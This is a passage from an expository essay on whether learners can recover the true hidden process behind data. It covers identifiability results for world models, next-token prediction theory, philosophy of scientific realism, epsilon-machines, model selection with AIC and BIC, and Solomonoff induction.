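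The most direct remedy is to intervene. *When Can World Models Recover Physical Laws?* (Yuan and Liu, 2026) compares two laws for an object moving around a fixed centre. Under one, the pull weakens with the square of the distance, as gravity does. Under the other, it grows in proportion to distance, as with a spring. If both pulls have strength 1 at distance 1, an object that starts there at the right speed follows the same circle under either law, so even an endless, noiseless recording cannot distinguish them. But if the object is released from rest at distance 2, it accelerates inwards at 1/4 under the first law and at 2 under the second. In the paper's example, the object's distances from the centre under the two laws differ by about 0.138 after 0.4 units of time. Repeating this experiment helps, unlike recording the circular orbit for longer. With a typical measurement error of 0.1,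 a single release would point to the wrong law about a quarter of the time, but the average of ten releases would do so only about 1.5% of the time.

Yuan and Liu prove that, given a suitably bounded set of candidate laws, a learner can recover the right one to any accuracy if and only if, for each pair of different laws, some permitted experiment can distinguish them. Sensor calibration also matters, because if the distance sensor is uncalibrated, a world twice as large with a sensor half as sensitive may produce the same readings as the original.

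Recording actions is not always enough to determine their effects. Zhang, Guan and colleagues (2026), in *On the Identifiability of Controlled World Models*, use "world model" for a model that predicts the next latent state from the current state and an action. They show that learning the state and learning the effects of actions require separate conditions. Suppose a room is z degrees away from its target temperature, its thermostat always sets the heater to a = −0.4z, and the difference halves every hour. One explanation is that the difference an hour later is 0.9z + a, so the heater causes most of the change. Another is that it is 0.5z whatever the heater does. Both explanations fit all the data, because the heater setting is always −0.4z.

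Random variation in the settings would reveal the heater's effect, but a little variation gives only weak evidence. Zhang and colleagues prove that if just 1% of the variance in the actions is independent of the state, a model's squared error on freely varied actions can be 100 times its error on the training data. Their theorems assume linear dynamics, Gaussian noise, and observations that reveal the whole state.

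### Learning from related observations

People already use some of these remedies when they train neural networks. In contrastive learning, an encoder (a network that turns an observation into a representation) receives pairs of related observations, such as two crops of the same photograph. Training pushes their representations together and those of unrelated observations apart. Zimmermann, Sharma and colleagues proved in *Contrastive Learning Inverts the Data Generating Process* (2021) that, under certain conditions, this training recovers the latent variables up to a rotation or reflection and a change of scale.

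The proof assumes that the latent states are spread evenly over a sphere, that the latent state of a related observation clusters around the original one in a particular bell-like shape, and that no two latent states produce the same observation. It also assumes that the encoder reaches the lowest possible loss with unlimited unrelated examples. The contrastive loss measures how far the encoder's estimate of which states are close together is from the truth. An encoder that minimises it must therefore preserve distances between latent states, and the only maps of a sphere that do this are rotations and reflections. The construction by Locatello and colleagues does not rule this out, because it preserves how often each state occurs but not which states are close together.

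Zimmermann and colleagues tested this on simulated data that a random neural network generated from ten latent variables. When the conditions held, a linear function of the representation accounted for 99.4% of the variation in the true variables, and it still accounted for more than 98% in several tests that violated them. The figure fell sharply when the latent states were more tightly clustered than the related pairs, because related and unrelated observations then look alike. Recovering each variable separately was harder. It requires a similarity measure that varies with direction, and in some mismatched cases the score for individual variables dropped to between 43% and 60%.

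Several papers from 2026 extend such guarantees to predictive training without unrelated examples. *When Does LeJEPA Learn a World Model?* (Klindt, LeCun and Balestriero, 2026) studies a method that makes the representations of neighbouring observations, such as successive video frames, similar while forcing the representations as a whole to have a Gaussian distribution. It counts a representation as a world model if it recovers the latent variables linearly. The proof, which was checked by computer except for some standard background results, assumes that the latent variables are independent Gaussians and that each has the same correlation between one observation and the next. If that correlation is 0.9, a linear function of the variables also has a correlation of 0.9, but a purely quadratic one has 0.81 and a purely cubic one 0.73. Any nonlinear distortion therefore makes neighbouring representations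 less alike, so the best encoder's output can differ from the true latent variables only by a rotation or reflection.

Klindt and colleagues also prove a converse, that among worlds with independent latent variables, a stable distribution and additive noise, only Gaussian variables guarantee linear recovery. Linear ICA fails on Gaussian variables because it is meant to recover the individual axes, and the Gaussian's symmetry makes them impossible to identify. Klindt and colleagues accept an unknown rotation, so they only need to rule out nonlinear distortions.

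The assumption that latent variables are Gaussian has practical consequences. When Klindt and colleagues trained an encoder on images of a simulated robot arm with randomly sampled Gaussian joint angles, it recovered up to 95% of the variation in those angles. When they trained on images of the same arm carrying out a task, the figure never exceeded 50%. The task data were not Gaussian, but they also broke other assumptions. The researchers acknowledge that observations alone cannot reveal whether the latent variables of the real world are Gaussian.

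*Understanding Self-Supervised Learning via Latent Distribution Matching* (2026) proves a related result for models that predict each latent state from earlier ones. The result does not restrict the overall distribution of the latent variables, but it constrains the form of the predictions and requires them to cover the latent space. *From Generalist to Specialist Representation* (2026) argues that recovering only the variables relevant to a task needs weaker assumptions than recovering the whole system. *Back to Parsimonious Latents* (2026) proves that models built on existing image representations can recover the task-relevant variables up to a linear map and a shift. The theorem still assumes that the learned model exactly matches the joint distribution of neighbouring observations.

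### A theorem about next-token prediction

None of these results concerns language models. Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, offer one that does. In their model of text, a set of hidden concepts c, such as topic, language or tense, produces both the context x and the next token y:

p(x, y) = Σ_c p(c) · p(x | c) · p(y | c)

The distribution p(c | x) is a belief state over concepts, given the text so far. The theorem is that the network's last-layer representation of the context, f(x), is approximately a linear transformation of the logarithm of this belief state:

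f(x) ≈ A · [log p(c = cᵢ | x)]ᵢ + b

Here the square brackets stand for a list with one entry for each possible combination of concepts, A is a fixed matrix, and b is a fixed vector.

The proof starts from how a language model computes its probabilities. It gives each token a score, f(x) · g(y), where g(y) is a list of weights belonging to that token. If the model's probabilities are exactly right, this score equals log p(y | x) plus a term that is the same for all tokens. By Bayes' theorem, for any combination of concepts that is possible given both x and y,

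log p(y | x) = log p(c | x) + log p(y | c) − log p(c | x, y)

Liu and colleagues average this equation over concepts, giving each combination the weight p(c | y). They then subtract the same equation for a reference token, which removes the shared term. Doing this for enough tokens, which can be called anchors, gives as many equations as f(x) has numbers, so they can solve for f(x). The first term on the right becomes A times the log belief, and the second becomes b. The third leaves a remainder, and most of the conditions are there to make it vanish:

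1. **Discrete concepts that carry all the relevant context.** Once the concepts are known, the context must add nothing about the next token. This is doubtful for real text. If a text repeats a telephone number, the next digit depends on the exact digits that came before. The "concepts" would have to include them, and would then no longer be a short list of ideas that people could interpret.
2. **Perfect prediction.** The model's probabilities must equal the true ones. Theorems of this kind usually assume this, but no real language model achieves it.
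3. **Diversity.** The weights of the anchor tokens must differ in enough independent directions. This is plausible for a large vocabulary.
4. **Near-invertibility.** The context and next token together must almost determine the concepts, so that the probability ε of everything but the likeliest combination is close to zero. Much text is too ambiguous for this, and Liu and colleagues themselves note that a speaker's intent or tone may not show in a sentence.
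5. **Little information in single tokens.** Seen without context, one anchor token must imply nearly the same distribution over concepts as another. Words such as "bonjour" and "hello" clearly differ in this respect. Liu and colleagues admit that the condition is hard to verify.
6. **Coverage.** After any given context, replacing one anchor token by another must hardly change the log probability of any combination of concepts.

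Liu and colleagues used probes for 27 concepts to try to check the fourth and fifth conditions in real models. Their stand-in for ε was 0.7473, which they call small, although the theorem needs a value near zero. This was the 5th percentile, so most contexts had higher values. They estimate the remainder by multiplying a measure of how much the tokens differ by |log ε|, and the result is low partly because the stand-in is so far from zero. The stand-in is crude, so this does not show that the condition fails, but it doesn't support the condition either.

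The coverage condition causes a deeper problem. By Bayes' rule, if swapping two anchor tokens hardly changes the belief about any combination of concepts, the odds between those tokens must be nearly the same for every combination, and therefore in every context. "Paris" and "Rome" could not both be anchors, because "The capital of France is" and "The capital of Italy is" give them very different odds. The theorem needs one more anchor than there are numbers in the representation, so a large model needs thousands. Unless the anchors' weights are close to violating the diversity condition, odds that barely vary with context mean that the representation barely varies either, which leaves little for the approximate theorem to explain. The exact version, with ε equal to zero, avoids the coverage condition, but its remainder generally contains logarithms of zero.

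The experiments are more persuasive than the proof. Liu and colleagues used pairs of words that differ in one concept, such as male and female or English and French. In models from the Pythia, Llama and DeepSeek families, the difference between the two words' representations largely aligned with a probe trained for the same concept, and much less with probes for other concepts. This held when they used separate words to compute the differences and train the probes. These results are good evidence that the models represent many concepts as directions, but they do not show that the directions come from a log belief state. Other researchers have traced the same pattern to the inductive bias of gradient descent, the standard method for training networks.

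Even if the theorem held exactly, one could not necessarily recover the belief state from the representation. Twenty-seven yes-or-no concepts have about 134 million combinations, and the log belief has an entry for each. If the representation has only a few thousand numbers, the matrix A must map many different beliefs to the same representation. The theorem also would not identify one set of concepts as the true one. If two sets gave the same probabilities for all text and both met the theorem's conditions, the same representation would be a linear transformation of the log belief over either set.

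## Is there more to a hidden process than the predictions it yields?

The two coin machines are observationally equivalent, and philosophers disagree about whether the difference between such processes matters. Some regard a hidden process as only a device for organising predictions. Others think a theory with the wrong hidden process is false, however well it predicts. They have usually argued about atoms and forces, but most of their arguments also apply to latent states.

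### Removing the hidden part of a theory

Instrumentalists regard a theory as a tool for predicting some observations from others. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Structural Realism* (2007) describes a version called semantic instrumentalism, in which words such as "electron" do not refer to anything. The best reason for instrumentalism is economy. The psychologist B. F. Skinner argued that if a stimulus determines an animal's inner state, and the inner state determines its behaviour, then psychologists can study how behaviour depends on the stimulus and ignore the inner state.

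In *The Theoretician's Dilemma*, Hempel (1958) extended this argument to all of science. Theoretical terms are unnecessary if they fail to connect observations, and also if they succeed, because a direct connection between the observations could then replace them. Hempel's simplest example is the rule that wood floats on water and iron sinks, which fails for some heavy woods and for hollow iron balls. A better law is that a solid floats if its specific gravity is less than the liquid's. But specific gravity is weight divided by volume, so one can rewrite the law using only those two measurements.

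Most theoretical terms have no such definition. The logician William Craig found a method in 1953 that works without one:

1. Divide the theory's vocabulary into observational and theoretical terms.
2. List every consequence of the theory that contains only observational terms. A computer could do this by working through all possible proofs, although the list would never end.
3. Use the listed sentences as the axioms of a new theory, but write the first one once, the second one twice (joined by "and"), and so on. Anyone can then check whether a sentence is an axiom by counting the repetitions and running the list that far.

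The new theory has exactly the same observational consequences as the old one and no theoretical terms. Hempel nevertheless thought science would lose a good deal by adopting it. The new theory has infinitely many axioms, which, as Craig himself admitted, "fail to simplify or to provide genuine insight". It also loses predictions that are probable but not certain.

Hempel illustrates this loss with a small theory of white phosphorus. According to the theory, white phosphorus has five symptoms. It smells of garlic, burns the skin, and dissolves in turpentine, in vegetable oils and in ether. It also catches fire in air warmer than 30°C. A chemist who finds all five symptoms in a sample will conclude that it is probably white phosphorus and expect it to catch fire above that temperature. But no observational statement follows from the theory with certainty, because other substances may share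 the symptoms. Craig's method therefore produces a theory with no empirical content, which cannot support the chemist's prediction.

A defender of prediction can recover the forecast with probabilities. Suppose one sample in 1,000 is white phosphorus, and each symptom occurs independently in a tenth of the other samples. A sample with all five symptoms then has about a 99% chance of being white phosphorus, and so at least that chance of catching fire. A table giving the probability of every combination of the six observable properties would yield the same forecast without mentioning white phosphorus.

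The table needs 63 independent numbers, but the hidden-substance account needs only seven if the six properties are independent in other samples. If chemists discover another property that white phosphorus always has, they must add one number to the hidden-substance account and 64 to the table. Hempel made the related point that scientists treat the observable signs of a hidden thing as symptoms and expect to find more of them. These are good reasons to use hidden variables, but an instrumentalist can treat these variables as convenient tools without believing that they refer to anything.

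Lutz reports in *On Hempel on Hempel* that Hempel later found the general picture of theories behind his essay "misleading in several respects". The example still shows that removing a hidden variable from a theory can preserve every strict consequence but lose the inferences that made the theory useful.

### Does success show that a theory is true?

Musgrave, in *The ‘Miracle Argument’ For Scientific Realism*, defines scientific realism as the view that science seeks the truth and sometimes finds it. The best-known argument for it comes from the philosopher Hilary Putnam, who called realism "the only philosophy that doesn't make the success of science a miracle". The argument is most persuasive when a theory predicts something new. In 1818, for example, Siméon Denis Poisson worked out that Augustin Fresnel's wave theory of light implied a bright spot at the centre of a round object's shadow.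 Poisson thought this absurd, but the spot appeared in an experiment.

Bas van Fraassen, an influential opponent of realism, replied that the success of science needs no miracle because scientists discard theories that fail. This explains why the surviving theories fit the observations used to select them. It is less clear that it explains why one of them would also be right about something nobody had tested.

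Other critics point out that the argument leaves out how common true theories are among the candidates. If one candidate in 1,000 is true and passes every test, while 5% of the false ones pass by luck, a theory that passes has only about a 2% chance of being true. With tests demanding enough that only one false theory in 100,000 passes, the chance rises to 99%, which is why realists stress surprising predictions. But no test, however demanding, can distinguish a true theory from an observationally equivalent false one.

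The history of science gives a further reason for doubt. Larry Laudan pointed out in 1981 that many successful theories relied on things scientists no longer believe exist. Fresnel, for example, took light to be vibrations in the ether, an elastic solid that supposedly filled all space. Realists have answered that "ether" really referred to the electromagnetic field, or that Fresnel's predictions never depended on it. Neither answer has won general agreement.

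Van Fraassen's own position, constructive empiricism, lies between realism and instrumentalism. He thinks science aims only at theories that are empirically adequate, meaning right about everything observable. A chemist who accepts atomic theory must believe it is empirically adequate, but can remain undecided about whether atoms exist. Unlike an instrumentalist, van Fraassen takes statements about atoms literally, as true or false.

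This view appeals mainly because it is cautious, since empirical adequacy is a weaker claim than truth and has the same observable consequences. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Constructive Empiricism* describes a difficulty that Gideon Rosen raised. An empirically adequate theory must be right about all observable events, including future ones and those that nobody ever sees, so a truly cautious person would believe only that the theory fits the observations so far. Van Fraassen replies that risking the belief that a theory is empirically adequate does not oblige anyone to take the larger risk of believing it is true.

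Van Fraassen's distinction between the observable and the unobservable differs from the distinction between observations and latent states. He counts something as observable if people would perceive it, without instruments, in suitable circumstances. The coins inside a sealed machine are observable because someone could open the machine and look. A theory that was wrong about the coins would not be empirically adequate, even if it predicted every printed result. Much of what is latent for a system that receives only text, such as whether a glass has broken, is also observable for people. Van Fraassen's caution about atoms is therefore no reason for such a system to disregard whether the glass has broken.

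### Knowing only the structure

John Worrall proposed structural realism in 1989 to reconcile the success of theories with their later replacement. When James Clerk Maxwell's electromagnetic field replaced Fresnel's ether, physicists kept Fresnel's equations for how much light a glass surface reflects. Worrall described the continuity as "one of form or structure, not of content". He concluded that we should believe what successful theories imply about how hidden things are related, but not about the nature of those things.

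This seems to suit latent states. An observer of the 0-1-random source might claim to know that it has three states arranged in a ring, without claiming to know what they are made of. But the mathematician Max Newman had already raised a serious problem for such claims in 1928, in response to Bertrand Russell.

In logic, any set of ordered pairs is a relation. For example, the pairs (teapot, spoon), (spoon, cup) and (cup, teapot) form a relation that arranges the three objects in a ring. The same can be done with any three objects, so the claim that some relation arranges hidden things in a ring is true whenever there are at least three of them. An observer who knows only this has learned almost nothing about the source.

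Structural realists usually make a richer claim, which they express using Frank Ramsey's method of replacing each theoretical term with a variable and asserting that something fills its place. For white phosphorus, the Ramsey sentence is roughly: "There are two properties such that anything with the first has the five symptoms and also the second, and anything with the second catches fire in air above 30°C." Like any Ramsey sentence, it has the same observational consequences as the original theory (Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, *Theoretical Terms in Science*, 2013). But two properties that nothing has would make this sentence true, so it does not require white phosphorus to exist.

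More generally, if a theory's observational part is correct and there are enough objects, there are always relations that make its Ramsey sentence true. *The Newman Objection to Ramsey Sentence Structuralism* (2013) notes that people often mistakenly take such a sentence to specify only the number of objects, when it also requires the theory to have an empirically correct model. But an empiricist already accepts that much, and a realist wants to know more.

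Some structural realists reply that only natural or causal relations should count. Others, including James Ladyman, deny that a relation is just a set of pairs and say it also involves facts about what would happen in other circumstances. Both replies exclude the teapot, because teapots don't turn into spoons, whereas the source in state S0 does move to S1. They make structural realism more informative, but they require knowledge of causes or possibilities that a list of pairs does not contain.

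### Using predictions as the state

Researchers in machine learning have shown that a system can keep track of its environment without representing hidden states. *Predictive Representations of State* (Littman, Sutton and Singh, 2002) describes an environment by the results of possible tests. A test is a sequence of actions and observations, and its prediction is the probability of getting those observations if one takes those actions. The state of the system is a list of predictions for a few well-chosen tests, from which one can calculate the prediction for any other test.

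The 0-1-random source has no actions, but it shows why this can work. Write p₁ for the chance that the next bit is 1 and p₂ for the chance that the bit after it is 1. These two forecasts determine the whole belief state:

b(S0) = (1 + 2p₂ − 2p₁) / 3  and  b(S1) = 2(p₂ − b(S0))

SR has the remaining probability. After the bits "10", for example, p₁ is 1/2 and p₂ is 3/4, which gives S0 and S1 a probability of 1/2 each. An observer could therefore store two forecasts instead of three probabilities, without referring to a latent state.

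After an action a and an observation o, Bayes' theorem gives the new prediction for a test t from the old history h:

P(t | h, a, o) = P(o, then t succeeds | h, a) / P(o | h, a)

Both quantities on the right are predictions from the old history, so updating does not require hidden states either.

Littman and colleagues prove that if an environment has a model with n hidden states, at most n tests are enough to predict the results of all the others. For each test, they list its probability of success from each hidden state, which gives a vector of n numbers. They keep adding longer tests whose vectors are not weighted sums of those already chosen. At most n vectors of n numbers can be independent, so the search stops with no more than n tests. The prediction for any other test is then a weighted sum of the predictions for the chosen ones.

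In their main example, an object is in one of five positions in a row. The action "float" moves it one step left or right at random, except that at either end it may stay where it is. The action "reset" moves it to the right-hand end, and the system observes a 1 only if the object was already there. The chance that a reset produces a 1 is 100% right after another reset, 50% after one or two floats, 37.5% after three or four, and eventually close to 20%. No fixed window of recent history is enough to predict this exactly, because the last reset may be arbitrarily long ago. But it is enough to keep two predictions, one for resetting now and one for floating once and then resetting. They are 50% and 50% after one float, and 50% and 37.5% after two, so the pair identifies how many floats there have been since the last reset.

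This result weakens the claim that a system must represent hidden states to track them. The system still needs rules for updating its predictions, so the result doesn't show that it can manage with less knowledge. The proof also starts from a model with hidden states, and Littman and colleagues left open how well a system could learn a representation made of predictions from data alone.

The representation is more than a summary of what usually follows what, because the tests cover what would happen after different actions. If the only action is to make a coin machine print, the predictions for the two coin machines are the same on every test. If jamming machine B's picker is also an action, some predictions differ. So what the predictions leave out depends on which actions the tests include.

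### Grouping pasts that have the same future

James Crutchfield and Karl Young proposed another way to define states without assuming any hidden machinery in 1989. Two pasts belong to the same causal state if they give the same probabilities for everything that could follow. The causal states and the transitions between them make up a model called the ε-machine. *Taxonomy of Prediction* (2025) writes the probability of emitting x and moving from causal state i to causal state j as

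Tᵢⱼ(x) = P(sⱼ, x | sᵢ)

Consider a machine that tosses a fair coin, prints 0 for heads and 11 for tails, and then tosses again. The printed digits have no gaps between the blocks. To find the causal states from this output alone, one first lists pasts by what has happened since the last 0:

| End of the past | Chance that the next digit is 1 | Number of 1s since the last 0 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1/2 | even |
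| 01 | 1 | odd |
| 011 | 1/2 | even |
| 0111 | 1 | odd |

We now compare entire futures, not just the next digit. When the number of 1s is even, the machine has finished a block, so all such pasts have the same future. When it is odd, the machine must produce a second 1 next, so these pasts also have the same future as each other. This gives two causal states, "even" and "odd".

The last step is to work out the transitions between states. From "even", the next digit is 0 half the time, which leads back to "even", and 1 half the time, which leads to "odd". From "odd", the next digit is always 1, which leads to "even". This two-state model predicts the digits as well as any model can from their past. No fixed number of recent digits is always enough to predict this well, because they could all be 1s, and then one couldn't tell whether the number of 1s since the last 0 is even.

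*Computational Mechanics* proves that causal states predict as well as any other summary of the past, and that they store the least information of any summary that predicts equally well. They are also unique, apart from differences that occur with probability zero. *Reductions of Hidden Information Sources* claims that the ε-machine captures all of a process's internal causal structure, and *The Origins of Computational Mechanics* (2017) calls the ε-machine the process's "effective theory".

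Machines that work differently can have the same ε-machine, so these descriptions can suggest too much. Suppose a second machine tosses its coin one block ahead and stores the result while it prints the current block. It prints the same sequences with the same probabilities as the first, so it has the same ε-machine. But someone who opened it could read the stored result and predict the next block with certainty, which is impossible from the causal states alone. And if someone replaced the coin with a two-headed one between blocks, the first machine would print 0 immediately, while the second would first print the block determined by the stored toss.

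The ε-machine can also be much larger than the process that generates the data. Imagine a source with two states, C and D. In C it always prints 1, then stays or moves to D with equal probability. In D it either prints 1 and stays or prints 0 and moves to C, again with equal probability. An observer who sees a 0 knows that the source is now in C. After n further 1s, the chance that the next digit is 0 is

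n / (2n + 2)

This is 0, 1/4, 1/3, 3/8 and so on, with a different value for every n, so each number of 1s needs its own causal state, and there are infinitely many of them. The smallest model that generates a process need not resemble the smallest summary of its past. Quantum-like latent models sometimes store less information than either, and some trained networks use them.

*Computational Mechanics* uses "causal" in an extremely weak sense, which it traces to the philosopher David Hume. In this sense, one kind of event causes another if the second regularly follows the first or, here, if the first makes the second more or less probable. *Causal blankets* (2020) adds that causal states are guaranteed to support claims about what would have happened under different conditions only if the system is fully observed. Otherwise, they show which pasts help predict which futures. The stored coin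 toss shows what can go wrong when part of the system is unobserved.

### When does a latent variable name a cause?

The same caution applies to latent variables in machine learning. Diagrams of models with latent variables often have an arrow from a latent variable z to an observation x, as if z caused x. In a variational autoencoder, for example, one network turns values of z into observations and another estimates z from an observation. Training makes the distribution of generated observations match the data. The mathematics doesn't require z to stand for a cause, and a powerful enough network could match the data even if z were meaningless noise.

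There is also a more general argument that z never causes x. A photograph of a handwritten digit comes from a person, a pen, ink and a camera, whereas the z in a model is an abstract summary of the picture. Also, z often describes the same moment as x, and a cause must come before its effect. On this view, one set of latent values may lead to the next in a loose sense, but only physical events cause observations.

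When a camera films a moving object, we can reasonably regard the object's position, orientation and velocity, together called z, as a cause of the image. This is also useful, because z can predict its own value a moment later, while a single image does not show how fast the object is moving. z can describe the object just before its light reaches the camera, so that the cause comes before the image. We can call z a cause even though the object is made of particles, just as we say that the position of a thermostat's dial causes a room to warm up.

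The example supports the causal reading only because z corresponds to something we could change. Moving the object changes the image in the way the model implies. If z were an arbitrary number that happened to help reproduce the image, there would be nothing in the world to change. The diagram would have the same arrow in both cases, so we have to look outside the model to decide whether its latent variable represents a cause.

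### Which senses of "the true process" survive?

In the least demanding sense, a system has found the true process if it predicts perfectly, giving every sequence of observations its correct probability, whatever hidden states it uses. Even an instrumentalist can accept this sense. Observationally equivalent models are then equally correct, and the ε-machine is a convenient standard form for all of them.

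In a more demanding sense, inferring a process also requires the right answers about interventions, such as jamming a picker or replacing a coin. Predictive state representations show that these answers can be given without referring to hidden states, as long as they cover the relevant actions. Interventions can distinguish processes that look identical to a passive observer. Whether two models are equivalent therefore depends on which interventions are allowed, and someone with a screwdriver may find differences that someone who can only press a button cannot. A realist and a constructive empiricist can agree about most such cases, because people could see or move many of the hidden parts.

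The most demanding sense concerns differences between processes that no possible observation or intervention would reveal. Realists can hold that there is still a fact about which process is the true one, and Newman's objection does not prove otherwise. But no experiment could show that a learner had got this fact right, and getting it wrong would never cause a prediction or action to fail. The claim that intelligence depends on finding the true process can therefore be tested only in the second sense, where two systems that predict equally well can differ in what they know about interventions.

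## Is the best predictor the one that has found the true process?

With limited data, the best predictor may be a model that leaves out part of the true process. This can happen even when the process is identifiable, meaning that enough data would reveal it. Even with unlimited data, a system can make excellent predictions by combining many candidate processes without identifying which one is true.

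### Leaving out a real effect

Suppose an outcome y depends slightly on a variable x, which has mean 0 and variance 1:

y = 0.05x + noise

The noise has variance 1, and a statistician has 100 observations but doesn't know that the coefficient on x is 0.05. A model that ignores x gets the process wrong and adds 0.05² = 0.0025 to the average squared error of new predictions. A model that estimates the coefficient gets the form of the process right, but the estimate has a variance of 1/100, which adds about 0.01. The model that ignores x therefore predicts better, with an error of 1.0025 against about 1.01. The estimate's standard error is 0.1, twice the true coefficient, so the estimate has the wrong sign about 31% of the time.

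With n observations the cost of estimating is about 1/n, so the true model predicts better only once there are more than 400. Shmueli (2010), in *To Explain or to Predict?*, gives a general condition for when omitting variables helps. For a single variable with coefficient β and noise variance σ², it amounts to

σ² > n · β² · (1 − r²)

where r is the correlation between the omitted variable and the best stand-in for it that the remaining variables provide. If r is 0.9, the threshold in the example rises from 400 observations to about 2,100, because the other variables already do most of the work of x.

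Shmueli uses this result to argue that researchers in many fields confuse explanation with prediction. Someone testing a causal theory wants as little bias as possible, whereas a forecaster wants the smallest sum of squared bias and variance. They may also need different variables. A study of what determines the final price in 461 eBay coin auctions left out the number of bidders because that number itself depends on the bidders' choices. A forecaster watching an auction in progress would include the bids so far, whatever caused them.

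A model can even predict usefully from a wrong explanation. Some networks trained on orbits have predicted better as they represented force less well. Shmueli gives the example of Ptolemy's astronomy, which navigators kept using long after scientists had rejected it. She therefore treats explanatory power and predictive accuracy as separate qualities and recommends reporting both. Prediction still helps test explanations, since a theory that forecasts much worse than the best available predictor must be missing something.

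### Choosing a model for truth or for prediction

Statisticians rarely know in advance whether an effect is large enough to include, so they use rules to choose between models. The best known are the Akaike information criterion (AIC) and the Bayesian information criterion (BIC). Let L be the probability, or probability density, that a model gives to the n observations when its d parameters have their best-fitting values. Each rule picks the model with the lowest score:

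AIC = −2 log L + 2d

BIC = −2 log L + d log n

A penalty is necessary because adding parameters never makes the fit to the existing data worse. AIC is designed for prediction. In large samples, fitting one more parameter to noise raises the log-likelihood of the existing data by 1/2 on average and lowers that of new data by 1/2. AIC corrects for this difference of 1, which becomes 2 on its scale. BIC is designed to find the most probable model. It approximates the probability of the data averaged over all possible parameter values. This average falls by a factor of about √n for each parameter, because the range of values that fit well narrows as data accumulate.

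In the regression example, AIC includes x if the estimated coefficient is more than 1.41 standard errors from zero. BIC's threshold is √(log n) standard errors, which is 2.15 for 100 observations and 3.03 for 10,000. If x has no effect, AIC still includes it about 16% of the time, however much data there is. BIC includes it 3% of the time with 100 observations and 0.2% with 10,000, and this rate continues towards zero as the data grow. A selection rule is consistent if its probability of choosing the true model approaches 1 as the data grow. BIC is consistent in this setting and AIC is not.

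BIC's consistency makes its predictions worse when effects are small. Suppose there are 10,000 observations and the true coefficient is 0.02, or two standard errors. BIC leaves x out about 85% of the time, which adds 0.0004 to the squared error, four times as much as estimating the coefficient would add. Any consistent rule has this weakness, because its threshold, measured in standard errors, must keep rising as the sample grows. Otherwise it would keep including useless variables with some fixed probability. As the threshold rises, the rule misses effects that are many standard errors in size, and the error from leaving them out becomes an ever larger multiple of the error from estimating them.

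Yang (2005), in *Can the strengths of AIC and BIC be shared?*, proved that, for regression in general, no selection rule can both be consistent and achieve the best worst-case rate, the fastest possible decline in the largest expected error as data accumulate. AIC achieves that rate, but Yang also proved that averaging the models' predictions, weighted by their Bayesian probabilities, does not. The same conflict arises in choosing how many hidden sources produced a set of observations. Nguyen and Nguyen (2025), in *Modifications of the BIC for order selection in finite mixture models*, show that for a simple family of mixtures of bell curves, any rule that consistently finds the right number has a worst-case error that exceeds the best possible by a factor with no upper limit.

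The worst case in these theorems allows the true effect to shrink as the data grow. With enough data, any fixed effect passes BIC's threshold, so for a fixed process with finitely many parameters, BIC chooses the true model and predicts as well as the best candidate. Ding, Tarokh and Yang (2018), in *Model Selection Techniques*, compared the rules on simulated series of 500 values. Each candidate model predicted the next value from a weighted sum of the last k values, and each rule chose k. Efficiency is the excess error of the best candidate divided by that of the chosen one, so 1 is perfect.

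| What the next value depends on | Average k, AIC | Efficiency, AIC | Average k, BIC | Efficiency, BIC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The last 3 values | 3.95 | 0.78 | 3.01 | 0.99 |
| The last 10 values | 6.99 | 0.71 | 4.02 | 0.55 |
| All past values, with declining weights | 9.34 | 0.77 | 5.39 | 0.56 |

BIC does clearly better than AIC when the true process is simple. In the second row the true model is among the candidates, but 500 values are too few for it to be the best predictor, and AIC does better than BIC by including more terms. The right choice also depends on the consequences of an error. Ding and colleagues give the example of medical researchers deciding which genes to study in expensive experiments. These researchers may prefer BIC, because AIC can select genes that improve predictions a little but whose effects are too small to confirm.

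Machine-learning researchers usually choose models by testing them on data held out from training. According to Ding and colleagues, this method behaves like AIC in large samples if the held-out set is small compared with the training set. It behaves like BIC only if the held-out set is far larger, which is the reverse of normal practice. So choosing the model that best predicts held-out data does not reliably find the true one, even with plenty of data.

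Statisticians have found ways round Yang's theorem by changing what counts as the worst case. *Reconciling Model Selection and Prediction* (2009) shows that the conflict disappears if one excludes a certain set of troublesome parameter values. *Minimax rates without the fixed sample size assumption* (2020) instead lets the worst case include the choice of sample size, which slightly changes the best achievable rate. Both aims can then be achieved with a method from *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner* (2008), which can switch from one model's predictions to another's as data accumulate. The conflict is real but can be mild. In the regression example, BIC's loss grows only with the logarithm of the amount of data.

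### Predicting with every program at once

A predictor doesn't have to choose a model at all. In the 1960s Ray Solomonoff proposed a predictor that uses every computable process at once, giving more weight to the simpler ones. It assigns a sequence x the probability

ξ(x) = Σ_ν w_ν · ν(x), with w_ν proportional to 2^(−K(ν))

Here ν(x) is the probability of x under process ν, and K(ν) is the length in bits of the shortest program that generates sequences according to ν. A process whose program is ten bits longer than another's starts with about a thousandth of the other's weight. After the predictor has seen x, the weight of each process is proportional to w_ν · ν(x), by Bayes' theorem. The predictor's forecast for the next symbol is the average of the processes' forecasts under these new weights.

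Suppose the true process is μ. Because μ is one of the terms in the sum, ξ(x) is at least w_μ · μ(x) for every sequence. The mixture's total log loss can therefore exceed that of μ by at most log₂(1/w_μ) bits on any sequence, however long, and this is no more than K(μ). An inequality between log loss and squared error, which Li and Teng (2026), in *Approximate Solomonoff Induction*, restate, then gives

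expected total squared error ≤ K(μ) · ln 2

The total covers all steps and all possible next symbols, and each error is the difference between the mixture's probability and the true one. If the true process has a 1,000-bit program, the total is at most 693. For a sequence of bits, a probability that is off by 0.1 adds 0.02 to the total, so on average the predictor is that far off fewer than 35,000 times in an infinite sequence.

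The bound holds even if the predictor never settles on one process. Evidence tends to shift weight towards the process that forecasts better, but if two processes' forecasts agree, the weights may stay divided without harming the predictions. For example, one coin might be fair, while another lands heads on toss n with probability ½ + 1/(4n), which is 75% on the first toss but 50.25% on the hundredth. Even infinitely many tosses of the fair coin would typically change the odds between the two hypotheses by a factor of only about two. A single endless recording therefore cannot settle which coin produced it, even though the two processes are not observationally equivalent.

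Solomonoff's predictor also cannot represent some differences between processes. *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* (2011) explains that a hypothesis in the theory need only be a probability distribution over observations, although people often imagine it as the mechanism behind them. The two coin machines are equally likely to print any given string, so they count as a single hypothesis.

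Hutter notes in *Convergence and Error Bounds for Universal Prediction of Nonbinary Sequences* that no computer can run the full scheme, but he shows that similar guarantees hold for smaller, computable collections of processes. Li and Teng connect these mixtures to language models. If a network trains on sequences from many sources, the predictor with the lowest average loss is the mixture of those sources, weighted by how common they are. The best predictor of such data would therefore assign probability to many processes and concentrate it on fewer of them as it read more of a sequence.

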